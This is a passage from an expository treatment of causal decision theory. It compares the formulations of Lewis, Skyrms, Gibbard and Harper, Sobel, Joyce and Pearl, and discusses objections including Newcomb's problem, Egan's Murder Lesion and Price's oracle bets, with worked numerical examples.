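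Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) treats Newcomb's boxes in the same way. It uses two hypotheses, each a set of counterfactuals with one for each option. In one hypothesis, the opaque box is empty whatever the agent chooses, and in the other it holds the million whatever the agent chooses. If x is the agent's credence that the million is there, taking only the opaque box has a utility of 1,000,000x and taking both boxes has a utility of 1,000,000x + 1,000, so the agent takes both.

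Sandgren and Williamson draw from this a general principle they call causal dominance. Causal decision theory never recommends an act that does worse than another on every dependency hypothesis, whatever the act is evidence for. The student's argument seemed to apply this principle, but her two states were not dependency hypotheses.

A Newcomb agent could also be unsure whether its choice affects the contents of the opaque box. If it suspects a trick that removes the million when someone reaches for both boxes, it should give some credence to a hypothesis on which taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,000. Once that credence passes 0.001, U-maximising recommends one box. Lewis's theory therefore recommends both boxes when the agent is sure enough that the contents do not depend on its choice, but not in every story that resembles Newcomb's.

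The formula also requires more of the agent's credences than V-maximising does. V(A) is defined whenever C(A) is greater than zero, but, as Rabinowicz points out, U(A) requires C(AK) to be greater than zero for every K in which the agent has any credence, because otherwise V(AK) is undefined. An agent that believed the predictor infallible would violate this condition, since it would be certain that it will not both take one box and find it empty. Lewis's ban on absolute certainty excludes such agents from his theory. Another solution is to replace V(AK) with the utility of the outcome that A would cause according to K, as Sandgren and Williamson do for cases without chance. This utility is defined even if the agent is certain that A and K will not both be true.

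### Skyrms and the factors outside the agent's influence

Skyrms reached nearly the same rule by a different route. He divided the world into factors that the agent's act may influence and factors that it may not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents his theory, the agent first works out the expected utility of an act for each complete combination of factors outside its influence. It then averages these figures, using its unconditional credences in the combinations as weights. If K is such a combination and Z is a possible specification of the factors within the agent's influence, Skyrms's formula is:

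U(A) = the sum over K of C(K) × [the sum over Z of C(Z|AK) × V(AKZ)]

The sum in square brackets equals V(AK) by the averaging rule, so the formula is the same as Lewis's. Any disagreement must then be about what K contains.

According to Gallow, Skyrms took K to be a maximally specific proposition about the factors that the agent cannot influence when it decides and that are causally relevant to the results of its acts. He preferred this description because he found counterfactuals ambiguous and did not want to rely on them without an analysis.

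Lewis thought that "factors" could have a narrow or a broad sense. In the narrow sense, causal factors are particular conditions, such as a lesion or a gene. In the broad sense, they also include facts about which of these conditions the agent can affect, how strongly, and in which direction. Skyrms's combinations are dependency hypotheses in Lewis's sense if "factors" is read broadly, but they may not be if it is read narrowly.

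The difference matters for an agent that is unsure of its own influence. Suppose that a lesion always brings the great evil and also inclines people to indulge in a small pleasure, with the values 100 and 1 as before. The agent is almost sure that it cannot affect the lesion, but it gives a little credence to the hypothesis that indulging produces it:

| Hypothesis | Credence | Value if it indulges | Value if it abstains |
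|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion is present whatever it does | 0.4975 | −99 | −100 |
| The lesion is absent whatever it does | 0.4975 | 1 | 0 |
| The lesion appears only if it indulges | 0.005 | −99 | 0 |

Here U is −49.25 for indulging and −49.75 for abstaining. The agent should indulge, because its credence that indulging does any harm is 0.005, which is below the threshold of 0.01.

Suppose the agent applies Skyrms's rule with factors narrowly construed, the lesion is the only relevant factor, and the agent is unsure whether the lesion is outside its influence. If it leaves the lesion out because of this doubt, it has nothing left to put in the partition, so it is back to V-maximising. With the same conditional credences in the evil as before, 0.6 and 0.4, it abstains. A slight doubt about its influence is therefore enough to make it act like the ostrich. Lewis held that V-maximising is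 wrong for an agent with such doubts for much the same reason as for an agent with none.

Keeping the lesion in the partition is no better, because the two states are then "lesion" and "no lesion", and indulging is better by 1 in each. The agent therefore indulges however likely it thinks indulging is to produce the lesion. If its credence in the third hypothesis were 0.05 instead of 0.005, indulging would be worse by 4 on Lewis's formula, but the narrow rule would still recommend it.

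The broad reading avoids both mistakes. The agent can't influence whether the lesion is within its influence, so the hypotheses include this along with everything else the agent can't influence. The agent can have any degree of uncertainty about its powers, which it expresses by spreading its credence over the rows of the table. Lewis concluded that Skyrms must have intended the broad reading, because Skyrms noted that the hypotheses already specify which narrow factors the agent can influence.

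The choice of reading often makes no practical difference. If the agent is sure how the lesion works and sure that its choice cannot affect the lesion, then the bad dependency hypothesis holds in all the worlds the agent takes seriously where the lesion is present, and the good one holds in those where it is absent. But Lewis thought it rash to assume that such a correlation always exists. The laws of nature partly determine what depends on what, so an agent may know every particular condition that bears on its choice and still be unsure of the dependency hypothesis because it is unsure of the laws. For instance, a patient could know from a complete scan that the lesion is present, but not know whether lesions of that type respond to diet.

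Lewis and Skyrms were both sympathetic to the view, which goes back to David Hume, that every contingent truth about a world holds in virtue of its total history of particular facts. If so, two worlds with the same history have the same laws and the same dependencies. Lewis argued that this doesn't establish the narrow reading, because the relevant facts might be patterns scattered throughout history, including the future and distant parts of the present. They need not be causal factors in the narrow sense, like a lesion that is present when the agent decides.

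Philosophers dispute how much this disagreement matters. Brad Armendt, who counted four versions of causal decision theory, thought them very similar in spirit but considered their differences philosophically significant. Gallow proves that the choice between Lewis's partition and Skyrms's has no effect on U under three conditions. One partition must be a finer division of the other. Each hypothesis, together with an act, must fix the objective chances of the outcomes, in the sense in which an atom has a certain chance of decaying this week. The agent's credence in each outcome, given the act and the hypothesis, must equal that chance. An agent with advance information about how a chance process will turn out does not meet this last condition.

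## Other ways to write the rule: counterfactuals, chances and causal probabilities

Lewis's formula weights dependency hypotheses. The theories of Gibbard and Harper and of Sobel instead weight the possible outcomes of an act, as a textbook expected-utility sum does. Lewis showed how to derive their formulas from his. The derivation works for most decisions, but it relies on assumptions about counterfactuals and chance that some causal decision theorists reject.

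### From hypotheses to outcomes

The first step is to split each hypothesis by outcomes. By the averaging rule, V(AK) is the sum of C(Z|AK) × V(AKZ) over the cells Z of any partition. Substituting this into the U formula gives:

U(A) = the sum over all K and Z of C(K) × C(Z|AK) × V(AKZ)

If the agent has no credence in AKZ, Lewis counts that term as zero.

To remove K from the value term, Lewis needs a partition that he calls rich. A partition with cells S is rich if V(AKS) = V(AS) for every option A, dependency hypothesis K and cell S. Once the agent knows what it did and which S came about, learning which dependency hypothesis is true doesn't change how good it finds the outcome.

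For the student deciding whether to study, "pass" and "fail" form a rich partition. Studying and passing has value 1 for her, whether or not she needed to study. If needless study would annoy her, this partition would no longer be rich, and she would need a finer one that divided passing by whether she was annoyed. The partition into single worlds is always rich, because a world settles everything, including which hypothesis is true.

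With a rich partition, V(AS) is the same for every K and can come out of the inner sum:

U(A) = the sum over S of [the sum over K of C(K) × C(S|AK)] × V(AS)

The expression in square brackets is the causal probability of S. For any proposition X:

C_A(X) = the sum of C(K) × C(X|AK) over all dependency hypotheses K

If the cells are single worlds W, the rule becomes:

U(A) = the sum of C_A(W) × V(W) over all worlds W

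This is an ordinary expected-utility sum, like the one Armstrong's value-selecting agents use. V(A) is the same sum with C(W|A) in place of C_A(W). The two probabilities differ only in how they weight the hypotheses, since C(X|A) is the sum of C(K|A) × C(X|AK).

In the example of the small good and the great evil, the agent has credence 0.5 that the evil will come regardless of its choice and 0.5 that the evil will not come regardless of its choice. If the agent takes the good, the causal probability of the evil is therefore C_G(E) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, while C(E|G) is 0.6. If the agent declines, the causal probability is also 0.5, although C(E|not-G) is 0.4. With g = 1 and e = 100, the utilities are −49 for taking the good and −50 for declining, as before.

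C_A is formally a probability function. It assigns probability 1 to A and leaves the agent's probabilities for the dependency hypotheses unchanged. But it doesn't describe what the agent will believe after acting. An agent that takes the good and updates on having done so will have credence 0.6 in the evil, and can foresee this. It uses 0.5 only to compare its options.

### Credences in counterfactuals

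Gibbard and Harper's rule contains no dependency hypotheses. Let "A → S" stand for the counterfactual "if A were done, S would happen". Their rule, which develops Stalnaker's suggestion, weights each outcome by the agent's credence in a counterfactual:

U(A) = the sum of C(A → S) × V(AS) over all S

Lewis derives it from his own formula by supposing that every dependency hypothesis is a full pattern, his term for a set of counterfactuals with exactly one for each option. The columns of the table about Bruce the cat were full patterns. If K includes A → S, then A and K together guarantee S, so C(S|AK) = 1. If K instead pairs A with some other cell, C(S|AK) = 0. The causal probability of S is then the agent's total credence in the hypotheses that include A → S, which is C(A → S).

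For example, the student had credence 0.2 that she would pass either way, 0.7 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 that she would fail either way. The first two hypotheses include "if she studied, she would pass", so her credence in this counterfactual is 0.9. The utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, the same as on Lewis's formula.

The derivation requires the cells of the rich partition to describe occurrences wholly distinct from the acts, since otherwise the counterfactuals would not express causal dependence. Lewis thought it safe to assume that some rich partition meets this requirement. The assumption may be harder to satisfy for an agent that cares about dependence for its own sake. For example, if a donor wants a charity to survive because of her gift, knowing that it survived would not tell her whether she got what she wanted.

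A more serious difficulty is that Gibbard and Harper's rule needs a fact about what would happen if the agent performed each option, and there may be no such fact. The corresponding logical principle is conditional excluded middle, which says that for any A and S, if A were done, then S would happen, or if A were done, then S would not happen.

Gallow shows that without such facts, an agent that follows the rule may take a bet on which it is certain to lose at least $99. The bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. Then neither "if the agent bet, it would lose $99" nor "if the agent bet, it would lose $100" is true, and an agent that knows this has credence 0 in both. The formula therefore gives the bet a utility of 0, the same as refusing.

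Accepting conditional excluded middle is not quite enough to prevent this. Stalnaker has defended an approach to indeterminacy on which a claim is true if it is true on every permissible way of settling what is indeterminate. On this approach, "Either the coin would land heads or it would not" is true, although neither half is. Gallow points out that Gibbard and Harper need one of the halves to be true, because their rule uses the agent's credence in each half separately.

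Lewis denied that there is always such a fact. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, A → S is true, roughly, if S holds in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A holds. Suppose nobody ever tosses a certain fair coin, and the laws of nature leave the result of a toss to chance. Among the worlds where someone does toss it, those most similar to ours seem to include some where it lands heads and some where it lands tails. If so, the coin might land either way if tossed, so it isn't true that it would land heads, and it isn't true that it would land tails.

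### Chances in place of outcomes

Lewis's remedy was to keep the patterns but change the second half of each counterfactual so that it is about chances. Even if there is no fact about how the coin would land, there can be a fact about the chance of heads. The dependency hypothesis now specifies what the chances of the various outcomes would be under each option. Lewis called such a set of counterfactuals a "probabilistic full pattern" (quoted in Gallow).

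Lewis connected these objective chances with credences in what he called the Principal Principle: roughly, someone who is certain that a coin is fair should have equal credence in heads and tails. An agent that supposes A and K are true knows the chance of S and, unless it has some advance information about the result, sets C(S|AK) equal to that chance. The causal probability of S is then the chance of S that the agent expects there would be if A were done:

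C_A(S) = the sum over q of q × C(if A were done, the chance of S would be q)

For the bet on the coin, the agent is certain that the chance of heads would be 0.5. Betting therefore has a utility of 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, and the agent refuses.

The formula also covers agents that don't know the chances. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, describes a biased coin whose chance of heads is either 2/3 or 1/3, and the agent has credence 0.5 in each. The causal probability of heads, if the agent tosses the coin, is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/2. This number combines the agent's ignorance about the coin with the randomness of the toss, so it differs from both possible chances.

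Lewis's rule is more general than Gibbard and Harper's, and reduces to it when every chance is 1 or 0, because a statement about chances then amounts to a statement about what would happen. His rule still requires that, for each option, there is a fact about what the chances would be if the agent took it. This is a special case of conditional excluded middle, which Gallow reports Lewis accepted "not without misgivings". Lewis was more confident that agents should maximise U than that every dependency hypothesis is a pattern of this kind.

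### Imaging

We can also describe C_A without separating out the hypotheses, by using imaging, which Lewis had discussed in a 1976 paper on conditionals. Imaging moves the agent's credence in each world to the worlds that would or might be actual if A were done. A world where the agent already does A may keep its credence.

The case of the small good shows how this differs from conditioning. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that it will take the good. Grouping the worlds into four kinds gives:

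| World | Credence | Conditioned on taking the good | Imaged on taking the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the good, evil comes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Takes the good, no evil | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Declines, evil comes | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines, no evil | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning discards the two rows in which the agent declines and doubles the other two so that they add up to 1. Imaging moves the credence from each lower row to the upper row with the same fate. If the evil is coming and the agent declines, the evil would still have come had the agent taken the good, so the 0.20 in the third row moves to the first. The 0.30 in the fourth row moves to the second for the same reason. The total credence that the evil is coming stays at 0.5.

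A world may also have a blurred image, with its credence spread over several worlds. Consider a world where the agent declines to bet on a fair coin that nobody tosses unless the agent bets. Half of that world's credence goes to a world where the agent bets and wins, and half to one where it bets and loses.

Sobel built his theory on images of this kind. He called the weights in an image tendencies. The tendency of an outcome at a world, given A, is the chance in that world that the outcome would come about if A were done. As Rabinowicz writes the rule, T(w|v, A) being the tendency of world w at world v given A:

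U(A) = the sum over v of C(v) × [the sum over w of T(w|v, A) × V(w)]

The expression in square brackets is the utility that A would have if v were the actual world. The agent averages these utilities over the worlds that might be actual, including those in which it does not do A. James Joyce adopted the same form in 1999. He thought a causal probability should express how likely the agent thinks a world would be if the agent performed the act.

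Lewis's rule fits this scheme too. In each world v, a dependency hypothesis K is true. If the agent spreads its credence in each v over the worlds where A and K both hold, in proportion to C(w|AK), the result is C_A. Once the agent has sorted the worlds by dependency hypothesis, its credences determine the images on Lewis's rule, whereas for Sobel the tendencies of the worlds determine them, whatever the agent believes about w given A and K.

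In some papers Sobel also gave a simpler rule for cases without chance, which replaces the usual counterfactual with a "causal" conditional. It holds if the outcome is already true and would remain true if A were done, or if the outcome is not true but would be a causal consequence of A. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, argues that the restriction to causal consequences is either redundant or harmful. If it excludes nothing, the rule reduces to Gibbard and Harper's. If it excludes some worlds that would result from A, the weights no longer add up to 1 and the utility of A comes out too close to zero.

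Schwarz illustrates the harm with an extreme reading, on which a whole world is never the causal consequence of an act. An act then gets weight only from worlds in which the agent actually performs it. Suppose the agent can have $1.00 or $0.50 and has credence 0.1 that it will choose the dollar. The dollar gets a utility of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the fifty cents get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the rule recommends the smaller sum. Schwarz doubts that Sobel intended anything like this, but the example shows why a causal theory cannot leave out everything the act does not cause. The act itself, its price and the settled past are all part of the world the agent is evaluating.

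### Pearl's do-operator

In computer science and statistics, the usual notation for causal suppositions is Judea Pearl's do(A). His models represent causal relations as arrows between variables. To work out the effects of doing A, one removes the arrows that lead into the variable for the act, sets that variable to A and leaves the other mechanisms alone. If Z ranges over the possible combinations of the act's direct causes, the result is:

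P(X|do(A)) = the sum of P(Z) × P(X|AZ) over all Z

This has the same form as C_A(X), with Z in place of K. Suppose the earlier state in the example has probability 0.5 and always causes the evil, and nothing else does. The probability of the evil given do(G) is then 0.5. C(E|G) is 0.6 because the state also makes the agent more likely to take the good, but this influence on the choice does not affect the probability given do(G).

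The two notions can still differ, because a causal model fixes what influences what, whereas an agent may be unsure which model is right. To get C_A, the agent has to work out P(X|do(A)) in each model and average the results, weighted by its credence in each model. It must use its present credences, not its credences conditional on A, or the act could again gain or lose utility as evidence about which model is true. Gallow counts decision theories built on such models as versions of causal decision theory, since their counterfactuals hold fixed every variable except the choice and the variables it influences.

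### Rabinowicz's objection and Lewis's postscript

If Lewis's images and Sobel's were always the same, their rules could never disagree. Lewis proposed that the images are the same when a dependency hypothesis completely specifies a world's tendencies for every option. In 1982 Rabinowicz argued that this reduction of one rule to the other fails. His objection depends on centring, the principle that if the agent does A in a world, the image of that world on A is the world itself.

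To illustrate the problem, suppose an agent can pay 1 unit for a chance to win 5 on a fair coin toss, and nobody will toss the coin unless the agent bets. There are three possible worlds: the agent bets and gains 4, it bets and loses 1, or it doesn't bet. With centred images, the tendency to win given a bet is 100% in the first world and 0% in the second, because the agent bets in both and each toss has a definite result. In the third world it is 50%. So the three worlds have different tendencies and, on Lewis's proposal, different dependency hypotheses.

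The hypothesis for the third world is true only where the agent doesn't bet, so the value of betting given that hypothesis is undefined. Lewis's rule therefore doesn't define a utility for the bet. Sobel's formula does, and if the agent has credence 0.25 in each of the first two worlds and 0.5 in the third, the bet's utility is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5.

Rabinowicz proved the general result. Suppose images are centred and the agent does A in some world u that has the same tendencies as v. The image of u on A is then u alone, by centring. Because v has the same tendencies, its image on A is also u alone. So if every option is compatible with every dependency hypothesis, no image can be blurred. Lewis held that they are always compatible and that some images are blurred, and he seemed to accept centring in his theory of counterfactuals.

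In a postscript to his article, Lewis replied that he accepted centring for counterfactuals but not for images. If the agent bets and wins, it is true in that world that if it bet, it would win. But the chance of winning was 50%, and the image has to reflect that chance. On this view the three worlds share one dependency hypothesis, on which betting gives a 50% chance of winning. The utility of the bet is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5, the same as Sobel's.

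The reply clears Lewis's theory of inconsistency, but it is more doubtful that it also shows the two theories are equivalent. Sobel left open whether tendencies are centred, and thought one could reasonably accept centring while allowing blurred images. Rabinowicz objects that Lewis's reduction would make this position incoherent, and considers this a good reason to reject the reduction.

The reduction also assumes that an agent's conditional credences match the chances. Someone may be certain that a bet has a 50% chance of winning, yet have a hunch that makes their credence in winning, conditional on making the bet, 0.7. The formula for Lewis's images would use 0.7, and Sobel's formula would use 0.5. Lewis set such agents aside because he had no firm view about what they should do.

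### Centred chances

Rabinowicz reread his letters to Lewis for a 2009 paper, in which he argued that causal decision theory would do better to accept centring. If an agent bets at good odds and loses, the bet was in a sense a mistake, however favourable the chances were. An agent that wants to know the actual utility of its act should count what the act actually leads to. The act's expected utility is then the agent's estimate of that actual utility, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in.

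If the agent performs the act, the centred chance of an outcome is 1 if the outcome comes about and 0 if it does not. If the agent does something else, the centred chance is the ordinary chance of the outcome given the act and every event, earlier or later, that does not depend on whether the agent performs it. Rabinowicz imagines two coins. The first is tossed whatever the agent does, and lands heads with chance 1/2. The second is tossed only if the agent accepts a bet that the two coins will match, and lands heads with chance 1/3. The ordinary chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. But if the agent declines and the first coin lands heads, the centred chance of winning is 1/3, because the agent would have won only if the second coin had also landed heads.

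Before the toss, the agent doesn't know how the first coin will land, so its expectation of the centred chance is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, which is again 1/2. Rabinowicz accordingly finds that his theory seldom changes what an agent should do, except in peculiar cases such as when the agent has news from the future. The theory does change the utility of an act in a particular world, which can depend on whether the agent performs the act there. In the earlier one-coin bet, the utility of betting is −1 in the world where the agent bets and loses, but 1.5 in the world where it does not bet.

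Rabinowicz thinks that Lewis should have welcomed centred chances, because they would have let him define his counterfactuals in terms of chance. On that definition, S would happen if A were done just in case the centred chance of S given A is 1. Centred chances are themselves hard to define exactly. Rabinowicz proposes defining them as the limit of the ordinary chance as time goes to infinity. This fails for an endless series of tosses of a fair coin that happens never to land heads. At every moment the chance that heads will eventually come up is 1, so the limit is 1, but the centred chance should be 0. He admits that he has no solution, but he thinks the idea is clear enough to use without one.

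### Conditioning or imaging

In *The faulty signal problem*, Listwa (2018) gives a new counterexample to Lewis's rule and argues that the rule makes no recommendation in a broader class of decisions than Rabinowicz had recognised. These decisions involve what Listwa calls counterfactual asymmetries. The rule makes no recommendation when the agent gives some K positive credence but AK zero credence, because V(AK) is then undefined. A rule based on imaging can still assign option A a utility, provided each world has an image.

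Listwa concludes from this that a genuinely causal decision theory requires imaging. Lewis's theory, Listwa argues, still treats the agent as a maker of evidence, because it revises beliefs by conditioning, as evidential decision theory does. Sobel's theory instead treats deliberation as supposing that an act is performed and working out, from the agent's causal views, what would follow.

This is partly right, since V(AK) is by definition how good the agent would expect the world to be on learning A and K. But Lewis's weights on the hypotheses do not change with A, and C_A is the result of imaging. The disagreement is about how to find the image of a single world. Lewis conditions within a dependency hypothesis, which can go wrong only if the hypothesis excludes an option or if, given the hypothesis, the act is still evidence of something further. In his postscript, Lewis said he had presupposed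 that every option is compatible with every hypothesis. A defender could say that Listwa's asymmetries violate this presupposition. The defender would then need an account of dependency hypotheses on which the presupposition always holds, and the most obvious account, that they are patterns of counterfactuals, does not guarantee this.

### Counterfactual or causal?

Brian Hedden (2023) raised a different challenge to the unity of these theories when he defended Gibbard and Harper's rule under the name "counterfactual decision theory" and argued that it is distinct from causal decision theory and better. Gallow replied that this rule is the most popular version of causal decision theory. Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all stated their theories with counterfactuals. Skyrms avoided them at first but accepted a counterfactual formulation once he had analysed the conditionals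 in terms of chance.

In one of Hedden's cases, an agent wants a window broken and sees someone else's rock flying towards it. If the agent throws a rock too, its rock will deflect the other and break the window. If it does nothing, the other rock will. Throwing is a waste of effort, and every version of causal decision theory ranks it below doing nothing. If the broken window is worth 10 and the effort of throwing is worth −1, Lewis's rule gives 9 for throwing and 10 for doing nothing, since the window breaks either way. An agent that valued acts by the good results they cause would have a reason to throw, because its rock would cause the window to break.

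Gallow explains the case by distinguishing two causal relations. In token causation, one particular event brings about another, as the throw would bring about the breaking. Causal influence is a relation between alternatives, and it is absent here because whether the agent throws makes no difference to whether the window breaks. Only influence gives an agent control over an outcome, and dependency hypotheses describe influence. Gallow grants that Lewis and others sometimes wrote loosely of acts that "cause good results", which suggests token causation.

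Hedden also worried that a causal theory would ignore the value an act has for its own sake. Someone may enjoy a walk before dinner, but the walk does not cause itself. In Gallow's version, the agent also cares whether dessert will be cake or jello, which the cook has already settled. Walking is worth 4 with cake and 2 with jello, while staying at home is worth 2 with cake and 0 with jello. With credence 0.5 in each dessert, walking has a utility of 3 and staying at home 1. The value of the walk itself counts because Lewis's formula uses V(AK), the value of the act together with the hypothesis, and not the value of what the act causes.

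Hedden's third objection concerns bets on deterministic laws, where the verdict depends on what one holds fixed when supposing a different act. Apart from that objection, Gallow's reply makes most of the dispute look terminological. The counterfactuals in Gibbard and Harper's rule must exclude back-tracking, as Lewis's do, and with that restriction they express what the agent can and cannot influence.

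Gallow finds one real disagreement between Hedden and Lewis. Lewis thought that even if there is no fact about which outcome an act would have, there would still be a fact about the chance of each outcome. Hedden thinks there may be no fact about the chances either. Joyce had given an example: if you had one more child than you will in fact have, what would be the chance that she became a dentist? Joyce answered that the actual facts do not make any particular chance reasonable. If so, no probabilistic full pattern would be true, and Lewis would need another way to specify his hypotheses.

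Joyce preferred imaging for this reason, but imaging does not remove the indeterminacy by itself. He required only that the causal probability of an outcome lie within limits set by the agent's beliefs about chance. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that an outcome would have a chance of 0.5 if it did A, and credence 0.4 that there is no fact about what the chance would be. The causal probability of the outcome must be at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and so must that of its absence, so the outcome may have any causal probability from 0.3 to 0.7. If the outcome is worth 1 and its absence 0, these limits do not settle whether the agent should prefer A to getting 0.5 for certain.

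## Where the rule is disputed: unstable choices, foreknowledge and determinism

Critics have raised problems for both parts of Lewis's formula, the credences C(K) and the values V(AK). When an agent's choice is evidence about what its acts would cause, C(K) changes as the agent deliberates. Cases with oracles or deterministic laws instead raise the question of what a hypothesis K should hold fixed when the agent supposes that it acts differently.

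### Acts that are evidence about their own effects

In both the case of the small good and Newcomb's problem, the agent's forecast of its own choice changes the utilities of both options by the same amount. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases in which the forecast changes how the options rank.

In the Murder Lesion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. A hit would be very good for her, but a miss would be very bad because Alfred would find out. If she does not shoot, life goes on as before. She is a practised shot, and she is fairly confident that she will not shoot. But she knows of a brain lesion that causes people both to attempt murder and to miss, and most people who shoot have it.

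Suppose that a hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that Mary would certainly miss with the lesion and certainly hit without it, and that her credence that she has it is 0.9 if she shoots and 0.1 if she refrains. There are then two dependency hypotheses, that she would miss and that she would hit. If s is her credence that she will shoot:

C(she would miss) = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

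U(shoot) = 10 − 40 × (0.1 + 0.8s) = 6 − 32s

| Credence that she will shoot | Credence that she would miss | U(shoot) | U(refrain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | −22.8 | 0 |

While Mary thinks she probably won't shoot, U-maximising recommends shooting. If she then decides to shoot, it recommends refraining. V(shoot) is −26 throughout, so a V-maximiser refrains. Egan thought refraining was clearly right, and that causal decision theory therefore gives bad advice to someone in Mary's initial state of mind. A causal theorist can't dismiss this as another case of managing the news, because Newcomb's predictor adds a million to both options or to neither, whereas the lesion determines whether shooting is better or worse than refraining.

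James Joyce replied in 2012 that Mary should not act on the figure of 4.4. In his view, an agent should act on its utilities only once they reflect all the evidence it can freely get about what its acts would cause. Mary's inclination to shoot is evidence of this kind. When she sees that shooting has the higher utility, she becomes more likely to shoot. That is evidence that she has the lesion, so she has to recalculate the utilities.

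Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, explains how Skyrms modelled such deliberation. The agent first works out the utility of its present state of indecision, which is the average of its options' utilities weighted by its credence that it will take each. It then becomes a little more confident that it will take any option with a utility above this average, and less confident about any option below it. It adjusts its other credences to match and starts again. In Mary's case the average is at first 0.05 × 4.4 = 0.22. Shooting has a higher utility than this, so s rises until it reaches 0.1875, where the two options have the same utility. Joyce accepted that Mary may then do either.

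This explains why Mary's first calculation isn't enough to justify shooting. It doesn't show that she should refrain, which is the verdict Egan wanted. If she chooses to shoot, her credence that she will miss increases towards 0.9 as she raises the rifle.

Gibbard and Harper had described a similar instability in 1978. Death has predicted whether the agent will go to Aleppo or Damascus, and is waiting in the predicted city. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the agent has credence 0.6 that Death is in Damascus, then Aleppo has a utility of 6 and Damascus 4. But as the agent sets out for Aleppo, it becomes more confident that Death is there, and Damascus starts to look better. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, considers this sensitivity to forecasts a defect, because a permission should not lapse when someone acts on it, but defends the comparisons that produce it. A friend who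 knew that Death was in Aleppo, and saw the agent heading there, would be right to think that going to Damascus would save the agent's life.

An agent's forecast of its own choice can also reinforce itself. In Fusco's example, a reliable predictor leaves $10 in Hoboken, where the agent lives, if she predicted that the agent would stay there, and $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that it would travel there. An agent that is 75% confident of staying assigns a utility of 7.5 to staying and 3.75 to travelling. Skyrms's process then makes it steadily more confident of staying, and it ends up with $10, although agents that travel usually find $15. Fusco is drawn to a version of the theory in which deliberation may pass through less favourable credences to reach a better end point.

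The dispute in these examples is about C(K), because Lewis's formula uses the agent's present credences even if deliberation is about to change them. Nobody disputes the values V(AK) or the choice of hypotheses.

### Updating on the act itself

Updating separately on each option would make the causal ranking the same as the evidential one. If the agent calculates the utility of each option with the credences it would have after learning that it takes that option, the weights are C(K|A) and the sum is V(A). Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes Lewis's warning that conditional credences would have given him "nothing different from V".

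The collapse requires a separate set of credences for each option. Consider a Newcomb agent that thinks the predictor is 99% reliable and becomes all but certain of its choice:

| The agent is all but certain that it takes | Utility of one box | Utility of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

A V-maximiser compares $990,000 with $11,000, which come from different rows. A U-maximiser compares the two figures within a row, and taking both boxes is ahead by $1,000 in each, so it still takes both boxes however confident it becomes about its choice. For Mary, the better option depends on the row. Refraining is worth 0 in both, but shooting is worth about −26 if she is all but certain that she will shoot and about 6 if she is all but certain that she will refrain.

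With a single set of credences, the two rankings must coincide if the act gives the agent no further evidence about what depends on what. The tickle defence is meant to show that deliberation brings a rational agent to this point. Joyce's principle requires less, as Mary's case shows. When her deliberation comes to rest, her credence that she would miss is 0.25, but it would still jump to 0.9 if she learned that she was going to shoot. U(shoot) is therefore 0, while V(shoot) is −26.

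### News from the future

An agent has foreknowledge, in Gallow's sense, if it knows about a future event and that event caused its belief. In these examples, the foreknowledge usually comes from an oracle. Lewis left such cases out of his theory and thought them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

The difficulty comes from Lewis's treatment of chance. If a hypothesis specifies only that a bet would have a 50% chance of winning, the agent still needs a credence in winning to work out V(AK), and the Principal Principle normally supplies 0.5. Information from an oracle can justify a different credence. Lewis thought it an obvious blunder to keep a credence of 0.5 in heads after learning that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. But once the agent uses other credences to work out V(AK), they may reflect news that the act conveys about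 things it does not influence, which U was supposed to leave out.

Price built a game around this tension. God offers the agent a choice of bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

A bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25, going by the chances. Satan then reveals that when the agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time, though the coin is still fair. Given this information, the bet on heads is worth $1 and the bet on tails $49.50.

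If the agent has to bet, its credence in tails is 0.99, and Lewis can recommend betting on tails. Suppose instead that it may decline to bet. Satan has told it only how the coin lands if it bets, so the information is conditional on an act, and Lewis's theory seems to require the agent to ignore it and bet on heads. Price concludes that Lewis faces three unattractive choices. Recommending heads in both versions contradicts his view of evidence from oracles, and recommending tails in both contradicts his decision theory. Recommending tails in one and heads in the other is implausible, since the option to decline a free bet should make no difference.

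Changing the weights on the hypotheses does not help. Lewis's hypotheses specify chances in such cases, so the only one to consider here is that the coin would have a 50% chance of heads whatever the agent did. Because that hypothesis has credence 1, U(A) equals V(AK), and the dispute is about which credences to use in calculating V(AK).

Price proposes changing what we mean by causation. Ned Hall had suggested that if a crystal ball is reliable, the chances must be strange, and rational credence can still follow chance. Price argues that causal beliefs should likewise depend on an agent's rational credences in outcomes conditional on its acts, assessed from the point of view of an agent deciding what to do. Causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem. Others may keep the ordinary notion of causation, but Price thinks the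 rational choice in those versions is still one box. In more realistic cases, he agrees with causal theorists and thinks evidential theorists should too.

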